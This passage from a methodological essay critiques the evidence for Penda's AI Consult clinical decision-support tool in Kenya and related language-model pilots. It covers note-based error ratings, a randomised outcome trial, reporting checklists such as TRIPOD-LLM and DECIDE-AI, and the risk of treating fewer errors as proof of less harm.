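This second problem also complicates the review's most worrying finding, that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice but reduced only 22% of the risks in their first notes. A clinician who changes nothing will appear to have adopted any advice that agrees with the original plan, whereas removing a risk takes effort. Part of the gap may therefore reflect inertia more than a preference for bad advice. Inertia was common, with clinicians keeping to a risky plan in 362 visits despite helpful guidance from the tool.

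### Version 2 and the 2025 comparison

Penda designed version 2 to be harder to ignore. It checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs. A green tick means it found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to open. A red alert appears on the screen, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda chose them at random within each clinic, so both groups worked in the same buildings with the same laboratories and managers. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in the background without showing its output. The groups had 57 and 49 members because some clinicians left Penda before the study started. The tool probably had some effect on the group without access, since one clinician who had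 it described a "ripple effect" on colleagues who didn't.

The study covered 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but the two groups add up to 39,579. The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits, which 108 physicians rated from the notes. OpenAI selected these physicians, 29 of whom were from Kenya. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

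The absolute error rates can be recovered from the relative reductions and the numbers needed to treat:

error rate without the tool = 1 / (number needed to treat × relative reduction)

For treatment, that is 1 / (13.9 × 0.127), or about 57%. Subtracting the absolute reduction of 7.2 points leaves about 49% with the tool. The same calculation for all four categories gives:

| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Reduction, physicians' ratings | Reduction, GPT-4.1's ratings | Kappa between physicians |
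| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 46.5% | 0.26 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 9.9% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 19.4% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 21.5% | 0.22 |

Adjusting for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients barely changed the results for diagnosis (16.8%) and treatment (12.2%).

These error rates are very high for clinics that had reported following national guidelines more than 90% of the time. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the university's centre for diagnostic excellence, suggests that the high starting rates and the non-standard measure of error may have inflated the reductions. High starting rates alone would not inflate them, because judging both groups by the same strict standard shrinks the measured difference. However, high starting rates do make the result harder to apply to clinics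 with fewer errors.

When two physicians rated the same visit, their treatment scores differed by at least two points a third of the time. Random disagreement tends to hide a real effect, so the low kappas are not a reason to dismiss the reductions. They matter more because they suggest that the notes often left room for interpretation, and the tool changed the notes.

### What the raters could see

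By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters compared with 490 in the other group. Fuller notes can lower the measured error rate without any change in care, as the earlier arithmetic on imperfect raters showed.

Several of the results fit that explanation. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, which raters could judge only from the note, and the smallest was in errors with tests, which are also recorded in the laboratory results. The treatment score depended partly on the notes too, because it covered patient education and follow-up instructions as well as drugs. A clinician who told a mother when to bring her child back, but didn't write it down, could have lost marks.

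Some of the improvement is harder to attribute to fuller notes. Clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer unsuitable drugs, and a prescription appears in the record however brief the note is. But raters use the symptoms in the note to judge whether a drug is suitable, so this measure still depends partly on how much the clinician wrote.

A related problem is that the language models' ratings may overstate the tool's benefit. GPT-4.1 and o3, both OpenAI models, agreed with the physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with each other, and both found a larger effect for treatment than the physicians did (21.5% and 19.1%). But a third OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had been checking the clinicians' notes and raising alerts about them. Managers tracked how many visits each clinician left with an unresolved red alert and coached those with high rates. The share of such visits fell to 20%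 in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Clinicians were therefore learning to resolve one OpenAI model's alerts before two other OpenAI models graded their work. Korom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

The alerts tracked quality as doctors judged it. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Clearing red alerts was therefore a reasonable goal, although a green alert was far from a guarantee of error-free treatment.

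Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. Some of the improvement may have come from clinicians spending more time on each patient.

OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and 17 of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Blinding kept the authors' hopes for the tool from influencing individual ratings, but it did not affect what they chose to measure, so not checking the care itself is a more serious weakness than the funding.

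Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. If the difference is real, confirming it would take about 24,000 independent patients per group, roughly three times as many as responded.

How patients feel is also a poor guide to whether their treatment was right. Patients who received unsuitable drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

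Staff reported 12 safety incidents during the study, and Penda's reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had caused none of them. One involved a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who died after seeing a clinician without access to the tool. AI Consult was running hidden from the clinician and had raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs. An infant whose clinician did have access also died after red alerts. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the display was unreliable in the first month.

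### The trial of patient outcomes

The randomised trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without version 2, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants, who didn't know which officers had the tool, phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Two family physicians then judged each possible treatment failure, also without knowing the patient's group. Failure could mean returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

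Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77). This result was not statistically significant, as the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08.

The crude and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to fail treatment whoever sees them, the group with more of those patients will do worse overall. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

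| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 35 of 1,400 (2.5%) |

Failures are less common with the tool at each clinic but more common with it overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Something similar but milder probably happened in the trial.

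The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so it does not prove a benefit. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, though this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

The comparison group may also have had some benefit from the tool. Many of its officers had probably used version 2 until a few days before the trial, unless the trial kept the groups from the previous study. In that study, clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts as the weeks passed, which suggests they learned from the alerts. If officers in the comparison group retained what they had learned, the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

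### What the trial could detect

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious, because the 2025 study had found only 13% fewer treatment errors, and most errors harm nobody. Even if treatment failures fell by 13% too, the rate would only drop to about 1.75%.

Detecting a fall of that size would take about 134,000 patients, using the trial's own allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gives a similar figure of about 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Running the trial longer at Penda would not be enough, because the comparison needs as much information as about 89,000 independent patients would provide. On the trial's assumptions, a hundred or so officers could never provide as much as 20,000 would, however many patients they saw. A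 large enough trial would need many more clinicians, probably from several networks.

Rarer events, such as hospitalisation and death, are even harder to measure. The trialists considered adding these two as a second main outcome, and PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, hired two outside academics to estimate how many patients this would require. The academics estimated that detecting modest differences would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

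The same limit applies to rare harms. Hospitalisation or death occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have greatly reduced the odds or almost doubled them. Reviewers found no serious harm from the tool among 4,693 patients, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,600. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, while its discussion says that the lack of a difference does not show that care with the tool is equally safe.

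### Better decisions or better notes

The trial also repeated the earlier finding about quality. Family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. So either the tool improved care too little to show up in patients' outcomes, or part of the improvement was only in the notes.

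The first explanation is plausible because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, argues in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common illnesses clear up without much treatment, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes very little. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of catching high blood pressure or anaemia.

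Some cases clearly involved more than paperwork. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. This case shows that the tool can catch a serious error, but not how often it does.

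Spending on antibiotics is broader evidence of a change in behaviour and doesn't depend on how a reviewer reads a note. After adjustment, it was 15 US cents per patient lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 4–25 cents), while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run. But the researchers added this analysis after the trial and did not correct for multiple comparisons. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) sets out a plan to examine how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics. Among patients with a fever, officers prescribed them to 76% with the tool and 79% without it, and correct use did not differ significantly. The savings may therefore have come from choosing cheaper drugs, which is useful but isn't a reduction in errors.

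The trial found no significant improvement in the other specific decisions it checked: the use of malaria drugs, and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Still, if the treatment plans were as much better as the ratings suggest, some improvement might have shown up in these decisions.

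A weak effect on care is partly explained by officers often not following the advice completely. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases. Penda had coached clinicians to act on alerts during the 2025 study, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The trial's result is a fair guide to what happens when a clinic installs the software and lets clinicians decide how to use it, and may understate what the tool can do with coaching.

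The strongest evidence for the second explanation comes from Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a similar tool at two clinics in Kano. Community health workers examined each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians also judged a sample of the plans from the written notes alone, as the reviewers in Kenya had done.

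The academic physicians preferred the plans written with the model's help, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the new plans were no closer to the physicians' own. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

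This result shows that reviewers who read notes can see an improvement that a doctor who examines the patient does not. Abaluck and colleagues make the same criticism of the 2025 Kenyan study, noting that a review of records can't account for information the clinician missed or chose not to write down. But the result doesn't show that AI Consult improved only the notes, because it came from a different tool, used by less highly trained staff whose plans never affected the patients' treatment.

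Outside experts have mostly welcomed the Kenyan research for testing the tool on real patients. Isaac Kohane of Harvard told TIME that the 2025 study set a powerful precedent. In a Michigan Public report, Jonathan Chen of Stanford praised the trial for going beyond simulations. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital, warned in the same report that even approved systems can cause harm and need continued oversight.

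AI Consult most likely improved both the notes and some decisions, but none of the four evaluations can show how much it improved each. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the anonymised notes, the tool's advice and the physicians' ratings within a year of publication. Other researchers could then check whether the tool's advantage shrinks when they compare notes of similar length. A more direct test would be to repeat the Kano method at Penda, with a second clinician examining a random sample of patients from both groups.

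## What a proof of concept may claim and how to report it

Few language-model tools have as much evidence behind them as AI Consult. Most have one small study, which can still be useful to other hospitals if its claims are limited to what was measured and it includes enough detail for readers to check it.

### What each stage supports

The claim a study can support depends mainly on whether clinicians acted on the tool's output and whether the researchers had a comparison group. These invented examples concern a prescription checker:

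| Stage | The evidence supports | The evidence does not support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored cases | "The checker flagged 18 of 20 errors in stored prescriptions." | "The checker prevents 90% of prescribing errors." |
| Silent running | "On live records, 45% of the checker's alerts were right." | "Clinicians will make fewer errors with the checker." |
| Supervised use | "Clinicians followed 65 of 70 right alerts and 15 of 30 wrong ones." | "The clinic makes fewer errors than it would without the checker." |
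| Controlled comparison of errors | "Clinicians assigned to the checker made errors in 8% of visits, compared with 10% for the others." | "The checker protects patients from harm." |
| Controlled comparison of patient outcomes | "Treatment failed in 1.5% of patients whose clinicians had the checker and in 2% of the others." | "The next version will work equally well in other clinics." |

Words such as "reduces", "prevents" and "fewer" compare care with the tool to care without it, so only controlled comparisons can justify them. In a proof of concept, the tool is usually tested on stored cases, run without showing clinicians its output, or used a little under supervision. Such a study supports statements about what the tool did, or what a few people did with it.

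Even a controlled comparison can mislead if the reviewers knew which clinicians had the checker or the clinicians chose whether to use it.

### What makes early evidence adequate

There is no minimum number of cases for a proof of concept, because a confidence interval shows readers how little a small sample can establish. A team with 60 cases can do all of the following:

- State the task and the comparator before testing. Otherwise, the developer can pick whichever comparison makes the tool look best. A study with no comparator should state that and avoid comparative words.
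- Test on cases that played no part in development. Otherwise, the score will probably be too high.
- Use raters who didn't build the tool, and report how often they agreed. Outsiders are less likely to excuse its mistakes, and the agreement figure shows how far the error count depends on opinion.
- Give raw counts with confidence intervals. "90% accurate" could mean 9 out of 10, with an interval of 60–98%, or 900 out of 1,000, with an interval of 88–92%.
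- Count the errors the tool introduced, or the harmful advice if nobody acted on it. Otherwise, readers see only the benefits.
- Show the worst failures in full. An average can hide a recommendation that would have killed someone, and other hospitals need the details to judge whether it could happen to their patients.
- Publish the model version, settings and prompt. Without them, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether the product on sale is the one the team tested.
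- Name the next study and the result that would stop the project. This makes it harder to present the pilot as the final word.

### Rewriting an abstract

This invented abstract has most of the usual faults:

> **AI assistant reduces medical errors and improves patient safety**
>
> Prescribing errors are a leading cause of preventable harm. We built an AI assistant on a state-of-the-art language model and tested it on 60 prescriptions. The assistant was 90% accurate and outperformed a pharmacist. These results show that the assistant reduces medical errors and improves patient safety, and they support its rapid adoption in clinics.

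The same study could be reported like this:

> **A language-model prescription checker tested on 60 stored prescriptions: a proof of concept**
>
> We tested whether the checker can find errors in outpatient prescriptions. Two pharmacists who had not worked on the checker independently judged stored prescriptions from one clinic (kappa 0.72), and a third settled disagreements. From these we drew 20 prescriptions with an error and 40 without, none of which we had used in development. The checker (Model X, version of 3 March 2026, prompt in appendix) flagged 18 of the 20 errors (90%, 95% confidence interval 70–97%) and 4 of the 40 error-free prescriptions (10%, 4–23%). A clinic pharmacist working alone flagged 14 of the errors (70%, 48–85%) and 2 of the error-free prescriptions. The difference in errors found could be due to chance (p = 0.22). The checker missed an overdose and a duplicate drug,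 and two of its false alerts advised stopping a drug the patient needed. No clinician saw the checker's output, so we did not measure errors in care or harm to patients. Next, we will run the checker on 2,000 consecutive prescriptions, again without showing clinicians its output.

The new title describes the study's design because many people read only the title. It no longer includes "reduces medical errors" because the prescriptions were old and the checker could not change them. Claiming "improves patient safety" would also require evidence about harm. The study has no error rate for care with the tool, so the earlier template for a complete claim cannot be used yet.

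The original "90% accurate" figure combined the 18 errors flagged with the 36 correct prescriptions passed, or 54 out of 60. It depends on the mix of cases. In a clinic where 5% of prescriptions contain an error, software that never raised an alert would be 95% accurate. The new version separates the two results and explains how the team chose the sample, so readers can work out how often the alerts would be right at their own clinic's error rate.

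The claim that the checker "outperformed a pharmacist" was based on the checker finding 18 errors and the pharmacist finding 14. In this example, the checker caught five errors that the pharmacist missed and missed one that the pharmacist caught. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The original claim also left out that the pharmacist raised fewer false alerts.

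The original didn't mention harmful advice either. The true rate could be as high as 11%, so two cases in 60 is less reassuring than it may sound. The new version names the model, where the original said only "state-of-the-art". It also replaces the call for rapid adoption with a plan to run the checker silently, which would show how it performs at the clinic's usual error rate.

### Two pilots from 2026

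In *From risk classification to clinical action*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five public chatbots the records of 20 people with diabetes and asked them to apply an international guideline on the risk of foot ulcers. All five assigned every patient to the correct risk category out of four. In the abstract, the researchers qualify this perfect score with a 95% interval for each chatbot, 83.9–100%, and warn that it leaves room for clinically meaningful errors in new cases.

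The chatbots also made no major safety errors in 140 answers, but according to the abstract, this does not establish safety in routine use. If the answers were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 2%. But they came from only 20 patients, whom the researchers treat as the independent units, and for 20 patients the limit is about 14%.

Wen and colleagues are just as open about the weaker results. The chatbots agreed with an expert panel on whether to refer the patient in 89 of 100 answers. For one patient, four of the five chatbots differed from the panel on some aspect of referral, even though the experts had been unanimous from the start. The paper describes its tidy, complete records as a best case. It does not rank the chatbots on how complete their advice was, because the two reviewers' completeness scores often differed. The study did not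 compare the chatbots with clinicians, and the paper does not claim that the chatbots reduce errors.

The other pilot took place in a radiotherapy department at the University of California, Los Angeles. Patients have a planning scan before treatment, and the order for the scan may say "lung" when the staff need to know which lobe. Hoxha, Savjani and colleagues (2026), in *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, tested whether Meta's Llama 3.3 could find the exact site in the physician's consultation note. They developed their prompts on 100 notes, revised them after checking 55 more, and tested the final version on another 52. They compared the model's answers with the treatment plans the department later delivered, which are a firmer reference standard than another reading of the same notes.

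| | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 44 | 8 | 0 |
| Medical physicist | 43 | 9 | 0 |
| Physician | 49 | 3 | 0 |

The abstract gives the model's accuracy as 92.3%, counting each partly correct answer as half correct. The model was fully correct on 85% of the notes (95% confidence interval 73–92%). Because a weighted score can hide important mistakes, the researchers examined all eight partly correct answers. In three, the model misjudged the number of sites to be treated, and in another three, it misjudged whether the treatment included nearby lymph nodes. The notes for the other two lacked the necessary information or were out of date.

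Hoxha and colleagues also explain that staff would still have to check the output, and that the tool can't correct a physician's mistaken intentions. The last sentence of their abstract is less careful, suggesting that language models "can be effectively integrated to streamline complex radiotherapy workflows in the clinic". No therapist used the tool in live care, and the study did not measure delays. The abstract could have ended by saying that the model did about as well as the physicist on 52 notes, and that nobody had yet tested whether it saves time or prevents errors.

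### A radiology result without a paper

*AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, December 2026) reported that radiologists made significantly fewer "major diagnostic errors" when software drafted their reports. The result appears to come from a company announcement rather than a journal article. Aidoc, which makes the software, issued the announcement on 30 November, and Imaging Technology News carried it in *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). The announcement describes the study as preliminary and the product, First Read, as investigational.

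First Read drafts a full report from the images. Independent specialists rated radiologists' reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which ones had involved First Read. They looked for discrepancies, meaning disagreements with the original reading, that were likely to matter clinically:

| | With First Read | Without | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Reports per discrepancy avoided |
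| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT | 2.4% | 4.4% | 45% | 2.0 points | 50 |
| Chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% | 31% | 1.5 points | 67 |

A discrepancy is not always an error, because the second radiologist may be wrong. "Major diagnostic errors" is therefore a stronger claim than the one in the announcement, although Yesil warns that more accurate drafts don't guarantee better patient outcomes. In Imaging Technology News, "peer-reviewed cases" means that other radiologists checked the reports, not that a journal reviewed the study.

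The study provisionally best fits the "controlled comparison of errors" row in the table of stages. Chance is unlikely to explain the result. If half the cases were CT scans, split evenly between the two groups, the 95% interval for the CT difference would run from about 1.3 to 2.7 points, or somewhat wider after accounting for radiologists who each wrote several reports.

The harder question is how each scan came to be read with or without First Read. Suppose the software had no effect, and radiologists had discrepancies on 2% of routine CT scans and 6% of complicated ones. If 90% of the scans read with First Read were routine, and 40% of those read without it were, the discrepancy rates would be 2.4% and 4.4%, as reported. Random assignment would rule this out. If radiologists or hospitals chose when to use First Read, a full paper would have to show that the two groups of scans were equally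 difficult.

Neither design would show that patients came to less harm. The Breakthrough Device designation that Aidoc (2026) announced in June for First Read's chest X-ray reports does not show this either. The designation is meant to speed up the US Food and Drug Administration's review of promising devices and is not an approval.

### Reporting guidelines

Several checklists set out what a paper should disclose. The most relevant for tests on stored cases is TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) published in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. It has 19 main items, 14 of which apply to every study. Researchers have to report the model's version and last training date, when they ran it, how they wrote the prompts and which data they used to write them, and the raters' qualifications and agreement. The panel planned to consider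 revisions every three months, so authors should check the guideline's website and cite the version they followed.

TRIPOD-LLM is meant for models that handle only text. *REporting checklist for FoundatIon and large laNguagE models (REFINE)* (Klontzas, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2026) is newer and also covers models that work with images. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* is specific to summaries.

DECIDE-AI applies once a tool starts to affect a few patients' care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, with 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. The first item, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, requires the title to identify the study as an early clinical evaluation. The guideline treats clinicians as participants alongside patients and focuses on safety and on how people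 work with the software. A team that skipped something on the list, such as how clinicians' performance changed with practice, should say so and explain why.

DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional because small live studies can rarely detect a difference in effectiveness. That is reasonable as long as authors who have no comparison group do not claim that errors fell.

CONSORT-AI extends the general CONSORT checklist for randomised trials. It dates from 2020 and adds 11 items to the 2010 edition, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* says that trials must report, among other things, how clinicians interacted with the AI, what skills they needed and an analysis of the errors. CONSORT was updated in 2025, so reports of new trials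 should combine that edition with the AI items.

A separate 2016 CONSORT extension covers randomised pilot trials. It requires "pilot" or "feasibility" in the title and objectives about whether a full trial could work, such as whether enough clinicians will take part. Authors must also justify the sample size, state any criteria set in advance for going ahead with the full trial, and explain what they would change in it. They should not use the pilot to test whether the tool works.

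SQUIRE 2.0 (2015) is for quality-improvement projects, such as a clinic that introduces a checker and tracks its own error rate. Its reporting items include why the team expected the change to help, the setting, how the project evolved and any unintended consequences.

Following a checklist doesn't make a weak design strong. Gallifant and colleagues state that their checklist is "not a quality appraisal tool", and Vasey and colleagues give a similar warning. A before-and-after study in one clinic could satisfy every item and still fail to separate the checker's effect from the effect of the flu season ending. But incomplete reporting makes any design hard to judge, and it is common. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies and found that none gave its prompts in full and only one cited a guideline for language-model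 research. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found that reporting was also inadequate in radiology.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

Models can change faster than rigorous trials can finish, and some developers argue that this makes such trials pointless. Hoxha and colleagues published their results in March 2026 on a model that Meta had released in December 2024. Wen and colleagues took only about seven weeks from ethics approval to publication, but their results describe public chatbots as they were on 4 and 5 August, and the companies could have changed them the next day. During a trial with 100,000 patients, a model might go through several versions.

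Claims that only an outcome trial could support still need one, even if the model changes too quickly for hospitals to wait for a trial of every version. Rapid change limits the developer's own pilots as much as it limits trials, because results from an old version are weak evidence about the new one.

Some evidence remains valid after the model changes. The share of alerts that clinicians read during a busy morning may stay much the same through several updates, while the rate of harmful advice can change with a single update. Comparisons of errors can also be fairly quick, and the one for AI Consult took less than three months.

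A developer can therefore build evidence in stages and retest each new version on whatever is most likely to have changed. Vasey and colleagues support changing a tool during early evaluation, provided researchers do so safely and report the changes, and then keeping one version throughout the larger trial. TRIPOD-LLM includes the results of any updated model among its reporting items.

Suppose a developer keeps 500 private test cases. The version used in the trial made 40 errors on them, and the new version makes 30. The new version might have fixed 25 old errors and made 15 new ones, so clinicians should read those 15 before anyone relies on the lower total. If none is dangerous, the true rate of new dangerous errors could still be as high as 0.6%. A few weeks of silent running would then show whether the new version raises about as many alerts on live records as the trial version and whether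 they are right as often.

A new version that does at least as well on stored cases could still help clinicians less, for example by worsening automation bias or alert fatigue. Retesting on stored cases can show that a new version is worse, but it can't confirm that the error reduction from the trial has lasted. Hospitals should therefore repeat the controlled comparison after a major change or several small ones. Until then, an accurate claim would name the versions: "Version 2 reduced errors in a trial, and version 4 has done at least as well on stored cases."

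## Why unproven claims of safer care mislead

Overclaiming often begins after a study ends. A developer may treat fewer errors as proof of less harm, or extrapolate a result from a few clinics to a whole country's patients. News reports then repeat the claim without its qualifications, and a hospital that acts on it can end up making more errors than before.

### Fewer errors and less harm

Surrogate outcomes such as error counts are quicker and cheaper to measure than harm, but a treatment can improve a surrogate outcome and still harm patients. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them were more than twice as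 likely to die as those given the placebo.

In patient safety, the longest record comes from computerised prescribing. Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, studied six units of a large hospital before and after doctors began ordering drugs by computer. They counted serious medication errors that nobody stopped before they reached the patient. The count combined errors that injured someone with errors that could have done so but didn't:

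| Per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors that injured a patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
| Errors that could have injured a patient but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| Total | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |

Total errors fell by 55%, but about 86% of that fall came from errors that hurt nobody, and the fall in injuries could have been chance (p = 0.37). A hospital that expected injuries to fall by 55% as well would have predicted 2.6 fewer injuries per 1,000 patient-days, about three times the actual drop of 0.8. The share of errors that injured someone rose from 44% before the change to 80% afterwards. Bates and colleagues mention the difference between the two kinds of error in their conclusion, but readers can easily miss it when someone quotes only the 55%.

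Software can also introduce errors. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, surveyed, interviewed and shadowed staff at a teaching hospital and identified 22 ways in which its prescribing system made errors more likely. For example, doctors mistook a display of the pharmacy's stock for dosage guidelines, and the system split a patient's drugs across several screens. Three-quarters of the junior doctors reported seeing each of these risks. An evaluation that counts only the errors a system was built to prevent would miss the errors it introduces.

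According to American Medical News (2005), critics replied that the researchers had studied a system dating from the late 1960s at a single site. Carolyn Clancy, then director of AHRQ, also cautioned that one hospital's experience with one product might not apply elsewhere. A more basic limit is that Koppel and colleagues didn't compare the system with paper, so they couldn't show whether it added more errors than it removed.

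A later study of more hospitals had the same problem. Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use* describes a review of 2,522 reported ordering errors from six sites, 51.9% of which were related to computerised prescribing. That percentage alone can't show that the computer caused the errors, because if doctors at those sites wrote nearly all their orders by computer, most ordering errors would involve it anyway.

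Reviews of the research have become more favourable. AHRQ PSNet's *Effects of computerized physician order entry and clinical decision support systems* (2011) summarises a 2003 review that found large reductions in potential errors, but the studies were too small to determine the effect on injuries. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) found that, in 16 studies, hospitals had 54% fewer medication errors with computerised ordering than with paper. Six of those studies also measured preventable injuries, which were 53% lower with computerised ordering (95% confidence interval 29–69%).

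This is the best evidence that errors and injuries can fall together, but it is fairly weak because 13 of the 16 studies were before-and-after comparisons and none reported how reliably its reviewers judged errors. The randomised rollout by Westbrook and colleagues later found that potentially harmful errors rose at first. A review for AHRQ, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2024), rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate that decision support reduces medication errors and low that it reduces injuries.

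### When an error count is good enough

An error count is a fair surrogate for patient harm when the errors lead to injury in a few well-understood steps, as when a doctor prescribes penicillin to someone with a severe allergy to it. A tool that reliably stops those prescriptions and causes no comparable errors elsewhere is valuable even without a trial that measures deaths.

An error count also has to reflect how dangerous the errors are. Nuckols and colleagues point out that taking a blood-pressure drug an hour late has little effect, while taking one intended for another patient can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Where they could, they excluded late doses, illegible orders and other low-risk mistakes, which may partly explain why errors and injuries fell by similar amounts in their review. At the Australian children's hospital, 71% of the patients harmed by an error had experienced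 a dose error (95% confidence interval 50–86%). A fall in dose errors there would be more reassuring than an equal fall in errors of all kinds.

The best support for using errors as a surrogate for injuries is a set of trials of similar tools in which larger falls in errors went with larger falls in injuries. A correlation between errors and injuries among patients isn't enough, because irregular heartbeats and deaths were correlated too. AI Consult doesn't yet have this support. Doctors rated its users' decisions better, but treatment failure did not change significantly, so researchers can't say how many failures a given improvement in the ratings would prevent.

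### Multiplying an early result

Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would avert 22,102 diagnostic errors and 28,880 treatment errors a year at Penda. They divided Penda's annual visits by the number needed to treat, which for diagnosis gives:

400,000 / 18.1 ≈ 22,100

However, the study did not cover all kinds of visit. Penda recorded 87,931 visits during the 79 days, and the researchers excluded 35,522 of them (40.4%). Most of the excluded visits were in categories where clinicians don't usually write notes in the electronic record, such as requests for an over-the-counter medicine or a laboratory test. AI Consult works by reading those notes, so it would have little to check in these visits. At the same pace, Penda would record about 406,000 visits a year, so the 400,000 almost certainly includes the kinds of visit that the study left out.

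| Projected errors averted per year | Diagnosis | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 400,000 visits, as published | 22,100 | 28,900 |
| Only the 59.6% of visits that were eligible | 13,200 | 17,200 |
| The same, with the study's 95% confidence intervals | 5,700–20,000 | 9,200–24,700 |

The second row's figure of 13,200 is slightly too low. The researchers excluded one clinic only because it was outside Nairobi County, but the tool would work there too. Adding all of that clinic's visits would raise the figure to about 14,100.

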